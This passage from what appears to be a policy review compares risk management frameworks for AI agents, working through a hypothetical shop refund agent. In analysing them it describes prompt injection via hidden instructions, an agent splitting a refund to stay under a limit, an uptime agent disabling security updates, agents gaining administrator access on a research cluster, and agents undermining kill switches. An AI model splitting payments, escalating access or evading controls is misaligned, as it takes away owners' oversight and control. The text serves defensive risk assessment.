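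| Who is responsible | Mainly the model's developer | The software's maker and whoever configures it | The developers of the model, scaffold and tools, and the organisation that deploys the agent |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. For example, software engineers also deal with accidental data loss, and organisations that train their own spam filters are responsible for those filters.

Agent security borrows most of its methods from older fields, but its combination of problems is new. The hardest problem to assign to an older field is an uncompromised agent that works around a safeguard, because the agent can search for a way around as persistently as an attacker while pursuing the task its owner assigned. Reliability engineers study failures without attackers, but the components they study don't search for ways around safeguards. Security engineers do plan for an opponent who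 searches, but they expect that opponent to want something the owner doesn't.

Groups of agents raise a similar difficulty. Hayum and colleagues cite *Cooperate or Collapse*, an experiment in which agents shared resources such as fish in a lake. Only two of the 15 language models tested managed the resources sustainably. Nobody attacked the agents, and the lake could be emptied without any single catch breaking a rule. However, economists have studied this problem for decades, so the missing theory may come from outside computer science. The more capable models did better, so the results may be a poor guide to current agents.

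Agent security is therefore intellectually a distinct applied field, even though most of its parts are old. This claim is weaker than Mallah's because it rests on how the problems combine and which remedies fail.

### One team or two

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that six agencies from five countries issued in May, advises organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks and not to treat it as a "separate or standalone discipline". The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

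One of their scenarios describes an attack that separate teams could miss. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's excessive rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action, so a team that checked only accounts and logs would see an authorised agent at work. A team that tested only the model might also find nothing wrong.

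The Hugging Face intrusion also suggests that dividing knowledge between groups is dangerous, because the people at OpenAI who handled a related outage didn't realize the importance of what another team had already seen.

Still, adding agents to the existing security team's list of systems isn't enough. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent may have permission to do this, and there is no intruder to detect. Whoever chose uptime as the goal is the person most likely to foresee the problem, and they may not work in security.

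Some organisations try to adapt their existing staff rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, treats agents as "digital employees" in its framework, according to *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*. The comparison is useful for assigning each agent a manager and removing its access when the job ends, but misleading if managers assume that the prospect of dismissal will restrain an agent as it might an employee.

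The best arrangement probably depends on what an organisation can change. A model's developer needs specialists in adversarial machine learning and alignment, because it can retrain the model. A large company that only uses agents could add a few such specialists to its existing security team. A small shop needs only one person who is responsible for its refund agent and can call on outside help for testing.

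The agencies argue for a single framework from principle, and evidence on how companies with one team or two have fared would be more convincing. But the difficulty of repairing a model also supports a single framework. The shop can't retrain the model when it finds a new injection, so the person in charge must be able to withdraw the refund tool that same day. That requires authority over accounts and permissions, which normally belongs to the people who run the shop's other systems.

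## What risk management frameworks for agents contain

A risk management framework helps an organisation decide what an agent may do, what could go wrong, how bad that would be, which limits to impose and who accepts the remaining risk. It also helps the organisation decide in advance when to withdraw a tool. The person responsible for the refund agent, for example, has to be able to withdraw its refund tool on the day an attack succeeds. The organisation should record these decisions in writing, because it will have to revisit them whenever the agent, its tools or its attackers change.

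AI risk management frameworks existed before agents became common. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consider it a strong foundation but not specific enough about systems that act over many steps, store memories and gain autonomy after release.

### Five frameworks

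Gekker and colleagues outline seven components of a framework for agents, starting with the agent's scope. They call the outline notional and propose that someone develop it into a prototype. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell security testing or agent oversight.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Its users list what an agent can do and then look up the risks that come with each ability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), has users score an agent on a form, which puts it in one of three risk tiers. Both frameworks are abbreviated as ARC, so "an ARC assessment" could refer to either.

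Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, also has broader guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore launched the framework in January, according to the digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

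The fifth framework is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). It extends NIST's general framework to agents.

| Framework | Starting point | What an organisation gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues' outline | The usual steps of risk management | Seven sets of agent-specific controls and records, not yet a working prototype |
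| GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | What the agent can do | A list of risks, each with scores and controls |
| TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework | Twelve scores and an autonomy level | One of three tiers, each with its own controls |
| IMDA's framework | Four areas: limits, human accountability, technical controls and end users | Guidance for each area, with company case studies |
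| UC Berkeley's profile | NIST's general framework | Guidance on risks such as collusion between agents |

The frameworks overlap a great deal, partly because they draw on each other. For example, IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent from GovTech's framework and two other sources. The frameworks' agreement on the main steps is therefore weak evidence that the steps work.

### Setting the agent's scope

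The first document is a scope statement, which lists the agent's purpose, the systems and data it may use, the decisions it may make and the cases it must pass to a person. An agent needs one because it chooses its own steps and has only the limits that someone sets, whereas ordinary software hardly needs one because its code determines what it does. Gekker and colleagues want technical controls to enforce the limits in the scope statement, such as restrictions on which tools the agent can call.

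IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that sorts mail into folders without supervision has high autonomy but a small action-space, while one that operates a computer through its screen has a large action-space even if a person approves every click.

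GovTech's framework describes an agent's action space as a list of capabilities, such as executing code or searching the web. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because dozens of search tools do the same thing, while one GitHub connector can do many things. A list of rules for every tool would also soon be out of date.

The refund agent has the capability the framework calls business transactions, and it also manages data when it looks up an order. Its owner might overlook a third capability, official communication. The agent speaks for the shop whenever it replies to a customer, and Khoo and colleagues list inaccurate promises among the risks of this capability. An agent that tells a customer "we will replace your kettle by Friday" may have committed the shop to something it can't do, even though no money has moved.

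The shop's scope statement could be short. The agent answers complaints about existing orders. It may read incoming mail, look up the order, refund the original card and reply to the customer. It may not change order records, write to anyone else or use the web. It must pass to a clerk any refund above the limit, any legal threat and any mail it can't match to an order.

### Five levels of autonomy

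Liu and colleagues grade autonomy with a scale by Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action | A clerk tells it to look up order 4417 and draft a reply |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | A clerk and the agent work on the same complaint, and either can take the next step |
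| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | It handles the complaint and asks a clerk whether a hairline crack counts as damage |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for approval in specified risky cases | It asks a clerk to approve refunds above the limit |
| L5 | Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it | It pays every refund and a clerk reads the log |

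IMDA cites the same work but uses four levels, with no separate level for an agent that leads and asks for advice. One of its examples is an agent that, like the refund agent, needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

The scale is easy to understand but hard to apply to a whole agent. If five refunds in a hundred trigger the limit, the agent is at L4 for those five and at L5 for the other 95. The label can matter because an L5 rating automatically puts an agent in the highest TrustX tier, while an L4 rating doesn't. A shop could therefore lower its agent's tier by requiring an approval that the clerk gives without checking. Yan's study of approvals suggests this is a real danger.

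### Identifying risks over a trajectory

The next document is a risk register, a list of what could go wrong. In GovTech's framework, each entry combines a source of risk, a way of failing and the resulting harm. The source can be a part of the agent (such as its memory), the design of the system around it, or one of its capabilities. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three ways of failing, and the refund agent could pay out money wrongly through any of them:

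- **The agent itself fails.** It misreads the delivery date and accepts a claim that arrived too late.
- **An outsider manipulates it.** A delivery note contains hidden instructions to pay.
- **A tool malfunctions.** The payment provider makes the refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and the customer receives the money twice.

One register can therefore cover harm with and without an attacker.

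The need to look at whole trajectories is specific to agents. Gekker and colleagues recommend mapping how an agent makes, revises and carries out its plans, and looking for risks that come from long runs, repeated tool use and delayed feedback. Suppose the refund agent owes a customer €90, which is above the €50 limit, and no clerk is available. It could pay €45 twice, keeping each payment within the limit.

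Delayed feedback is a subtler problem. A customer promises to return a kettle, the agent refunds the money, and ten days later an empty parcel arrives. By then the shop has recorded the case as a quick success. If the owner uses those records to decide whether to raise the agent's limit, the limit will go up for the wrong reason.

Khoo and colleagues provide a draft register of 46 risks and suggest keeping only entries that research or real cases support. This keeps the list short enough to read, but it also leaves out anything that hasn't happened yet. Before July 2026, that would have included an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The shop could list such speculative risks on a separate page and check it when something odd turns up in the logs.

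### Putting a number on the loss

The most direct way to rate a risk is to estimate the expected loss in money. The figures here are invented, and describe a larger shop that trades in dollars, uses the same agent and has not yet limited its refunds. It receives 10,000 mails a month, of which one is hostile. A hostile mail hijacks the agent 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's public competition, and a hijack costs $20,000. The expected loss is

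1 × 0.005 × $20,000 = $100 a month.

If the refund tool refuses to pay more than $200, the expected loss falls to

1 × 0.005 × $200 = $1 a month.

To achieve the same reduction by making the model more resistant, its developer would have to cut the success rate from one in 200 to one in 20,000.

If 100 of the mails are hostile, both figures rise a hundredfold, to $10,000 without the cap and $100 with it. The cap still removes 99% of the loss, but it now saves the shop $9,900 a month instead of $99. The number of hostile mails therefore affects which controls are worth paying for. Suppose the shop can enforce the cap only by having a clerk handle larger refunds, at a cost of $500 a month. The clerk is worth paying for only if at least six of the month's mails are hostile, and the number of hostile mails is the figure the shop knows least about.

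The calculation with the cap also assumes that a hijacked agent makes only one refund. If one hostile email can trigger 100 refunds of $200 each, the loss is back to $20,000. The cap has to apply to the total the agent pays out over a trajectory or a day, which is another reason to examine more than single calls.

An expected loss is also hard to check against experience. With one hostile email a month, the estimated rate is about one hijack every 200 months, or nearly 17 years. If that estimate is right, the owner has about a 94% chance of seeing no loss in the first year. If hijacks are ten times as likely, the chance is still about 54%, so a year without losses is weak evidence for the estimate.

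### Scores and tiers

Many risks have no obvious price, so frameworks commonly score them instead. In GovTech's framework, an organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. It sets one threshold for impact and another for likelihood, and deals with the risks that reach both. Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical research agent that reads the web. An injection from a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company's thresholds are 3 and 4, so this risk needs controls. Ten of the 38 risks that apply to the agent need them.

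The attack has a likelihood of 5 because people have already demonstrated it and it requires no special access. This score describes how easy the attack is rather than how often it will happen. The dollar shop could give hijacking a 5 because anyone can send an email, or a 1 because it expects one success in 17 years. Both scores are defensible, so the organisation needs to define likelihood before scoring.

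Requiring a risk to reach both thresholds can also exclude rare disasters. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would exclude the theft of the entire customer database if it scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keep a common nuisance that scored 3 and 4. A sensible fix is to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

The TrustX framework rates the agent as a whole. Liu and colleagues score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the actions it may perform, the number of people a failure could affect, the sensitivity of the data and how easily someone could undo the agent's actions. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, so that several low scores can't hide a serious one. An agent whose highest score is 2 is in Tier 2, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can be in Tier 1.

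Liu and colleagues also calculate the average score, with 1.5 as the boundary between low and medium risk, and say that this helps to separate the two lower tiers. Under their published rules it can't, because an agent without a 3 needs several 2s to average 1.5, and a single 2 already puts it in Tier 2.

### One agent, two ratings

Liu and colleagues demonstrate their method on typical agents of seven kinds. Their transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 15 out of 36, which puts it in Tier 2. The refund agent is of the same kind, but a plausible scoring gives it 21 points and puts it in Tier 3. The two agents' scores differ on six of the twelve dimensions.

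| Dimension | Sample transaction agent | Refund agent (illustrative) | Reason for the refund agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | Each step depends on the one before |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | It executes payments |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | It uses an outside payment provider |
| Persistence | 2 | 1 | It has no memory between mails |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | The shop can cancel a delayed refund but can't recall an email |
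| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | Data can leave through replies and payment requests |

The sample agent's score for action authority is hard to justify. The rubric reserves a 1 for agents that only read or advise and a 3 for agents with full authority to execute transactions, which is what a transaction agent is for. Correcting that one score would move the sample agent to Tier 3 as well.

Suppose the shop applies GovTech's framework to the same refund agent, with the $200 cap in place. The relevant risk in the register is the unauthorised execution of business transactions. Khoo and colleagues count existing safeguards when they score impact in their research-agent example, so the shop can count the cap. It might score the impact as 2, because it can lose at most $200 on a refund. With an impact threshold of 3, this risk needs no further controls.

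The refund agent is therefore in Tier 3, the highest tier of the TrustX rubric, while its most obvious risk falls below the other framework's threshold. The rubric counts the authority to make payments but not their size. Tier 3 requires third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may require board approval, even though the expected loss is perhaps $1 a month.

The TrustX rating has the advantage of being harder to dispute. A developer who wants a project approved can easily argue that an impact score should be 2 instead of 3, but can't easily deny that the agent makes payments. However, because the rating is strict, its tiers don't separate agents well. Four of the seven sample agents are in Tier 3 and none are in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types is in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their method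 may be too restrictive, and reply that early attention to serious risks helps products last longer. Even if that is true of each product, a company with 50 agents in Tier 3 still has to decide which to examine first.

An organisation could reasonably use both methods, with the tier used to decide who has to review an agent and the register used to decide what to change.

### Choosing controls and accepting the rest

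This step produces a control plan, which assigns controls to each risk that needs them, and a statement of residual risk for someone to sign. Khoo and colleagues divide controls into three levels. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and should consider level 2 controls for high-risk systems. One suggested control for unauthorised transactions is to let the agent only propose a payment and have separate software carry it out. The dollar shop's cap would be a rule in that software.

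The levels don't always match how well a control works. For untrusted text in an agent's instructions, Khoo and colleagues' level 0 requirement is to put markers around the text and tell the model to treat it as data. They place a stronger measure at level 2, which is to have a separate model extract only the required fields. Nasr and colleagues got past defences based on marking text more than 95% of the time, while a separate reading model is part of the designs that limit what an injection can do. Yet in the research-agent example, Khoo and colleagues rate one such risk as unlikely because the agent uses markers. A shop that copied this reasoning would record a low risk while relying on a weak defence.

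IMDA distinguishes controls in the prompt from structural and rule-based ones. If a register recorded the type of each control, a reviewer could more easily spot risks that depend on a prompt alone.

Some controls take effect only when the agent changes. Gekker and colleagues suggest listing new abilities that trigger a review, such as writing to disk, changing system settings, using sensitive interfaces or creating more agents. For the refund agent, the list might include any new tool, a higher refund limit and a new model version. Even a seemingly minor addition, such as a browsing tool, would need review because it would let any website feed text to an agent that can make payments.

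Khoo and colleagues expect considerable risk to remain after these measures, including new attacks that guardrails miss and risks that arise only when two capabilities combine. In the shop's statement, the owner could accept up to $500 a month in false refunds and no loss of customer data beyond a single order. An exact figure is useful even if it is a guess, because the owner will know when losses have exceeded it.

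### Testing before release

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the whole task, follows policy and uses its tools properly, whereas testers of a spam filter can compare its answers with the correct labels. Gekker and colleagues add tests under stressful conditions, such as conflicting goals, hostile interference and missing information. Testing should produce a report and a decision on whether to release the agent.

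The shop could run the agent on a copy of its order database, with a fake payment provider that records requests and moves no money. The test emails would include honest complaints, false claims and hidden instructions. In some runs, the lookup tool would return nothing. Other runs would test whether the agent looks for a way around the limit when a customer demands an immediate refund and the only clerk is away. The testers would compare the recorded requests with the payments the policy allows, because the agent can write a polite and accurate reply after issuing a wrong refund.

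A few hundred tests can't rule out rare errors. If none of 300 independent test emails leads to a wrong refund, the true error rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). For a shop that gets 10,000 emails a month, that would be 100 mistakes. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, or one mistake a month, the shop would need about 30,000 tests without an error. This is a strong argument for a gradual release, which IMDA recommends. The agent might at first handle only refunds below $20, with a clerk checking each one, and get more freedom as it makes more correct decisions.

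### Monitoring and responding

Monitoring requires a log, a set of alerts and a schedule for reading both. Gekker and colleagues say it should cover the agent's decisions and tool calls as they happen, and be more intensive for agents with more autonomy. They also want each action to be traceable to the agent's configuration, its permissions at the time and the person supervising it. Without this, an engineer may be unable to reproduce a mistake because the supplier has since replaced the model. The log also needs protection, since it will contain thousands of customers' names and addresses.

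The refund agent's alerts could track the number of refunds per hour, repeated payments on one order, and replies that mention a second customer. None of them would catch a single false $150 claim in a busy month, but the owner has already accepted that loss.

The people who oversee an agent need monitoring too. In its May revision, IMDA added advice to track how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. A clerk who approves 200 refunds in a row, each within three seconds, is probably not reading them. A low override rate alone is ambiguous, because the agent may be right. The shop could test whether the clerk is reading the claims by occasionally adding an obviously false one to the queue.

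The response plan states what happens after an alert and who may do it. Gekker and colleagues list containment, reduced privileges and rollback among the responses. The response can be graded, because the shop can lower the agent's autonomy and leave it running. At the first suspicious refund, the owner revokes the agent's credential at the payment provider. The agent continues at L1, drafting replies for a clerk to send. Someone then cancels the refunds still on hold, searches the log for similar emails, and adds the new trick to the register and the test set.

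A plan of this kind works only if the agent can't interfere with it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises UC Berkeley's profile on these grounds. The profile covers agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude, but, according to the criticism, its controls assume that agents won't do these things. The criticism is fair for the most capable agents. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and a switch on that cluster might not have stopped them. The criticism applies much less to the refund agent, which has no tool that reaches the payment provider's settings. In practice, the switch should be in a system that the agent has no credentials for.

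Switching an agent off is also harder if nobody can do its work. Handling 10,000 mails a month at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, the work of five full-time clerks. If the shop has let four of its five clerks go, its owner will hesitate to switch the agent off. IMDA's revised framework warns that staff who rely on agents may lose their skills, which can threaten business continuity.

### Assigning responsibility

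The final document names a person for each risk, control and approval. Assigning these responsibilities is harder than for most software because several organisations shape what an agent does. One company trains the model, another may sell the platform, and a third builds the application. IMDA separated platform providers from application developers in its May revision, and advises organisations to define responsibilities internally and with their suppliers.

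At the shop, the owner signs the residual-risk statement and decides the refund limit. The firm that built the scaffold must fix a faulty limit and tell the shop before changing the model. A named clerk reads the alerts and may revoke the payment credential without asking anyone. The clerk also needs to know what the agent can do and what data it can see. IMDA treats this knowledge as a minimum for anyone who works with an agent.

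Khoo and colleagues recommend that developers in larger organisations fill in a form listing the agent's capabilities, risks and controls, and that a central team check it, because this also gives the organisation an overview of all its agents. Gekker and colleagues warn against having another agent do the check, because agents trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

### What trials have found

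Khoo and colleagues apply GovTech's framework to two hypothetical systems, a research agent and a coding agent, and say it has not yet been evaluated empirically. Their examples don't match the published register, which contains only 46 risks. They count 48 applicable risks for the coding agent, and their list of risks that need controls for the research agent includes numbers 53 and 54. The examples probably refer to a longer version of the register. The document is a useful draft, but an organisation would need to check each entry before relying on it.

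Organisations have more practical experience with IMDA's framework. IMDA has applied it to the open-source assistant OpenClaw and published case studies from companies such as the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the case studies show organisations using the framework to deal with multi-agent systems, agents from other suppliers and people's tendency to trust automated decisions too much. Such cases can show that the framework's steps are workable, but showing that the steps prevent harm would require comparing similar agents with and without them. Companies also have little reason to volunteer their failures for a government guide.

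IMDA's changes after feedback from more than 60 companies may be more informative. It added two risk factors, a system's complexity and its use of other companies' products. It also added procedures for managing changes, because a small change to a complex system can have a large effect. These additions suggest that the first version didn't adequately cover what happens after an agent's release or the parts of an agent that its owner doesn't control.

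Liu and colleagues describe their TrustX scores as illustrative and concede that different users may score the same agent differently. These differences matter more than usual because a single 3 puts an agent in Tier 3. Suppose an agent belongs in Tier 2, and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each of the twelve dimensions. If these errors are independent, the agent has a 46% chance of ending up in Tier 3 (1 − 0.95¹²). Several teams could measure the size of this problem in a few days by separately scoring the same ten agents.

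## Where current practice is immature

An organisation can measure how far raters disagree about an agent in only a few days. Other things it needs to know are harder to find out, for example how often attackers will try, how much a successful attack will cost and whether the controls prevent any losses. Researchers haven't yet solved some of these problems, and organisations haven't applied the decades-old solutions to others.

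### Success rates without frequencies or losses

The expected loss from attacks on an agent is the product of the number of attempts N, the chance p that each succeeds and the average loss L from a success. Hijacking tests estimate only p. Suppose good tests put p within a factor of 2 of its true value, while the owner's guesses at N and L could be wrong by factors of 10 and 5. The expected loss could then be wrong by a factor of 100, and measuring p perfectly would reduce that factor only to 50.

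Records of past incidents could replace some of the guesswork, but calculating how often incidents happen also requires a count of the occasions when one could have happened. The Agent Incident Registry has 451 records but no such count. If they came from ten million agent sessions, the rate would be about one in 22,000, and if they came from ten billion, about one in 22 million. The shop's owner would make very different decisions at those two rates.

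The number of incidents is uncertain too. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, says AI labs have disclosed about 30 and counts more than 80 himself. As an executive at a security company, he has a commercial reason to count generously, but the labs have a reason to count narrowly. Neither figure is much help in estimating incidents at ordinary companies, which may never notice that an agent overstepped and seldom have to report it if they do.

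The companies that run agents are best placed to improve the data, because they know how many sessions they handle. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts showed that a developer can check its records at that scale. A useful report would give the number of sessions searched, how many went beyond the agent's scope, and the losses each of those caused. It would also estimate how many violations the search missed, for instance by planting some and counting how many the search found.

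### Tests that age quickly

Newer models resist a fixed set of attacks more easily, partly because developers train against similar attacks. A falling attack success rate may then reflect familiarity with old attacks more than resistance to new ones, such as those CAISI developed for its hijacking tests. A benchmark can also become too easy for newer models, which makes it unsuitable for testing defences, as happened with Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark and GPT-5.5.

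One response is to keep the test material secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the test questions, but it doesn't help when attackers invent a method the test doesn't include. Someone has to keep writing new attacks, which costs money every year.

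The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body for AI developers, asked CAISI for repeatable ways to measure both reliability and resistance to prompt injection, and for adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments. These requests are hard to meet with one test. A test with fixed attacks is easy to repeat but becomes outdated, while a test with inventive attackers stays difficult but its results depend on who the attackers are. If the attack success rate falls from 5% to 2% between two contests, the model may have improved or the contestants may have been less skilled. Publishing both kinds of result, with the attackers' time and computing budget, would make the numbers easier to interpret.

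Most public tests are also short. AgentDojo's plans average about five tool calls, and Gray Swan's competition excluded attacks that unfold over several turns. An agent that works for hours can make hundreds of calls, so these tests can miss errors that build up slowly or a false memory that takes effect a week later.

This problem is worse for uses that require high reliability. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises responses to CAISI's request for information, including one in which Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, each step of a 50-step task would have to succeed about 99.998% of the time for the whole task to succeed 99.9% of the time.

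Showing that an agent is this reliable also takes a lot of testing. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99.9% reliable, and about 300,000 to show that it is at least 99.999% reliable. If each test lasts an hour, 300,000 tests take about 34 years of running time. A developer can run thousands of tests in parallel, but would have to repeat many of them after each change to the model or its tools.

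Tests of several agents together are rarer still. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to make their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The number of combinations grows quickly. A company with ten kinds of agent has 45 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or agents that belong to suppliers and customers. The Frontier Model Forum lists interaction between agents as a separate research subject because it brings new risks and also gives defenders new opportunities.

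### Guidance

In May 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-5, a summary of the responses to its request for information. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, reviewed more than 80 substantive filings. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one for agents. Filers including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike wanted fixed rules, like the shop's refund limit, to be applied by at least one control outside the model. The combination filers recommended most often was least privilege, isolation and supervision while the agent runs.

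The filings also contain more specific disagreements, which general guidance such as "use a sandbox" tends to leave out. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, argued for sandboxing agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program in one container reach the others. Each virtual machine has its own operating system.

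Many filers recommended the kind of product they sell. Companies that sell identity software, for example, asked NIST to treat agents as identities with their own credentials. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested experts would be. ACT, an association of app developers, worried that guidance designed for the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. The shop has the same problem, because it can't staff a security centre to watch one refund agent.

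The Frontier Model Forum told CAISI that significant gaps remain in guidance on how to give agents access to tools, how agents should operate in complex environments, and how several agents should interact securely. Its four main concerns are agents that act harmfully, leaks of sensitive data, attacks on a model's training, and unsafe configuration.

Engineers already know more about some of these four than others. The Forum calls prompt injection, a main cause of harmful actions, a "currently unsolved weakness". Unsafe configuration means deploying an agent without proper authentication or connecting it to systems it wasn't designed for, and traditional security has dealt with such mistakes for decades. An injection that would otherwise cause one strange reply can become a serious breach when the configuration is also unsafe, so fixing the configuration reduces the damage from prompt injection.

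### How experts rank the work

At a workshop held by Gekker and colleagues, 14 security experts from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for AI security. Seven more experts rated how difficult each would be. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness.

The two positions are compatible because the scores measure different things. Importance is the average expert rating. Cost-effectiveness compares importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. A framework can therefore rank higher on cost-effectiveness than on importance if it is fairly easy to write and few people are working on it.

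| Priority area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and incidents | 2nd | 6th |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3rd | Not in the top ten |
| Formal proofs of security properties | 9th | Not in the top ten |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10th | 4th |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | Not in the top ten | 2nd |
| Incident response playbooks | Not in the top ten | 3rd |

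The exact positions in the ranking deserve little weight. If the 14 participants had scored each area out of ten, and their scores typically differed from the average by two points, the average would have a standard error of about 0.5 (2/√14). Two areas with averages 0.3 apart could easily swap places if the organisers repeated the workshop with other participants. The ranking is weaker evidence that exactly nine things matter more than a framework for agents than it is that experts consider such a framework worth having.

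The study also has commercial conflicts of interest, which it discloses in detail. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, and two of them are co-founders and part-owners. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for security testing, which could expand the company's market, ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents and could benefit from a framework like the one the study recommends.

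RAND, the research institute where several of the authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method could favour the companies involved. This is a useful safeguard, but reviewers can check a ranking more easily than notice an option that nobody offered the participants. A repeat with more participants and with organisers who sell none of the services would be better evidence.

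NIST has started to expand the brief treatment of agents in its taxonomy of attacks. In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). The draft adds an index of these attacks, so a company's risk register could refer to a particular class of attack. The index could also provide classes for several entries on OWASP's list that had no match in the 2025 edition. The public can comment until 18 December.

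### Adoption ahead of controls

The think tank CNAS, for which Hayum and colleagues wrote their submission, expects one of two outcomes if agents spread without mature frameworks. Organisations could be so cautious that adoption stalls, or they could adopt agents unchecked until a serious breach occurs. Both can happen at once, for instance if a bank bans agents but its employees use them on their own phones.

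Good survey evidence on the gap is scarce. Gekker and colleagues cite the World Economic Forum's 2025 cybersecurity outlook, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. In the Forum's 2026 edition, that share had risen to 64%, so the 2025 result describes current practice poorly.

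Neither survey result measures the controls on agents. A company that uses no AI tools may still expect AI to affect cybersecurity because criminals use it. Another company's process for evaluating AI tools might cover where the supplier stores data but ignore what an agent is allowed to delete. A better survey would sample agents and record whether each has its own account, what it can change and who can switch it off. Surveys by security vendors warrant extra caution because vendors benefit when respondents appear unprepared.

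*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic study, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so this is evidence about openness more than about safety. But customers choosing between agents can use only what developers publish.

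Organisations also seem to neglect controls that have been standard for years. NIST staff have seen people share too many of their own credentials with agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* says that when an agent uses an employee's account, no one can tell from the log which of the two acted. Companies have long avoided this problem with other automated programs by giving them separate accounts.

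It is therefore useful to separate what engineers can already do from what still requires research.

| Weakness | What engineers can do now | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in text | Limit what a hijacked agent can reach | Making a language model reliably separate instructions from data |
| Excessive permissions | Remove them and let credentials expire | Predicting which permissions an open-ended task will need |
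| Agents that use people's accounts | Give each agent its own account | Tracing authority through several agents and organisations in a standard way |
| Agents that work around safeguards | Keep the safeguard on a system the agent can't reach | Estimating from tests how often a model will try |
| Damage that nobody notices | Log every tool call and keep backups out of the agent's reach | Reliably recognising a harmful sequence of permitted steps |

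The remedies in the middle column would prevent or limit much of the damage in the cases described so far, including the deletion of Lemkin's database. But they take time and make agents less convenient, which is probably why organisations skip them. A company that waits for the right-hand column before acting on the middle one accepts risks it could reduce today.

### Standards for agents and their identities

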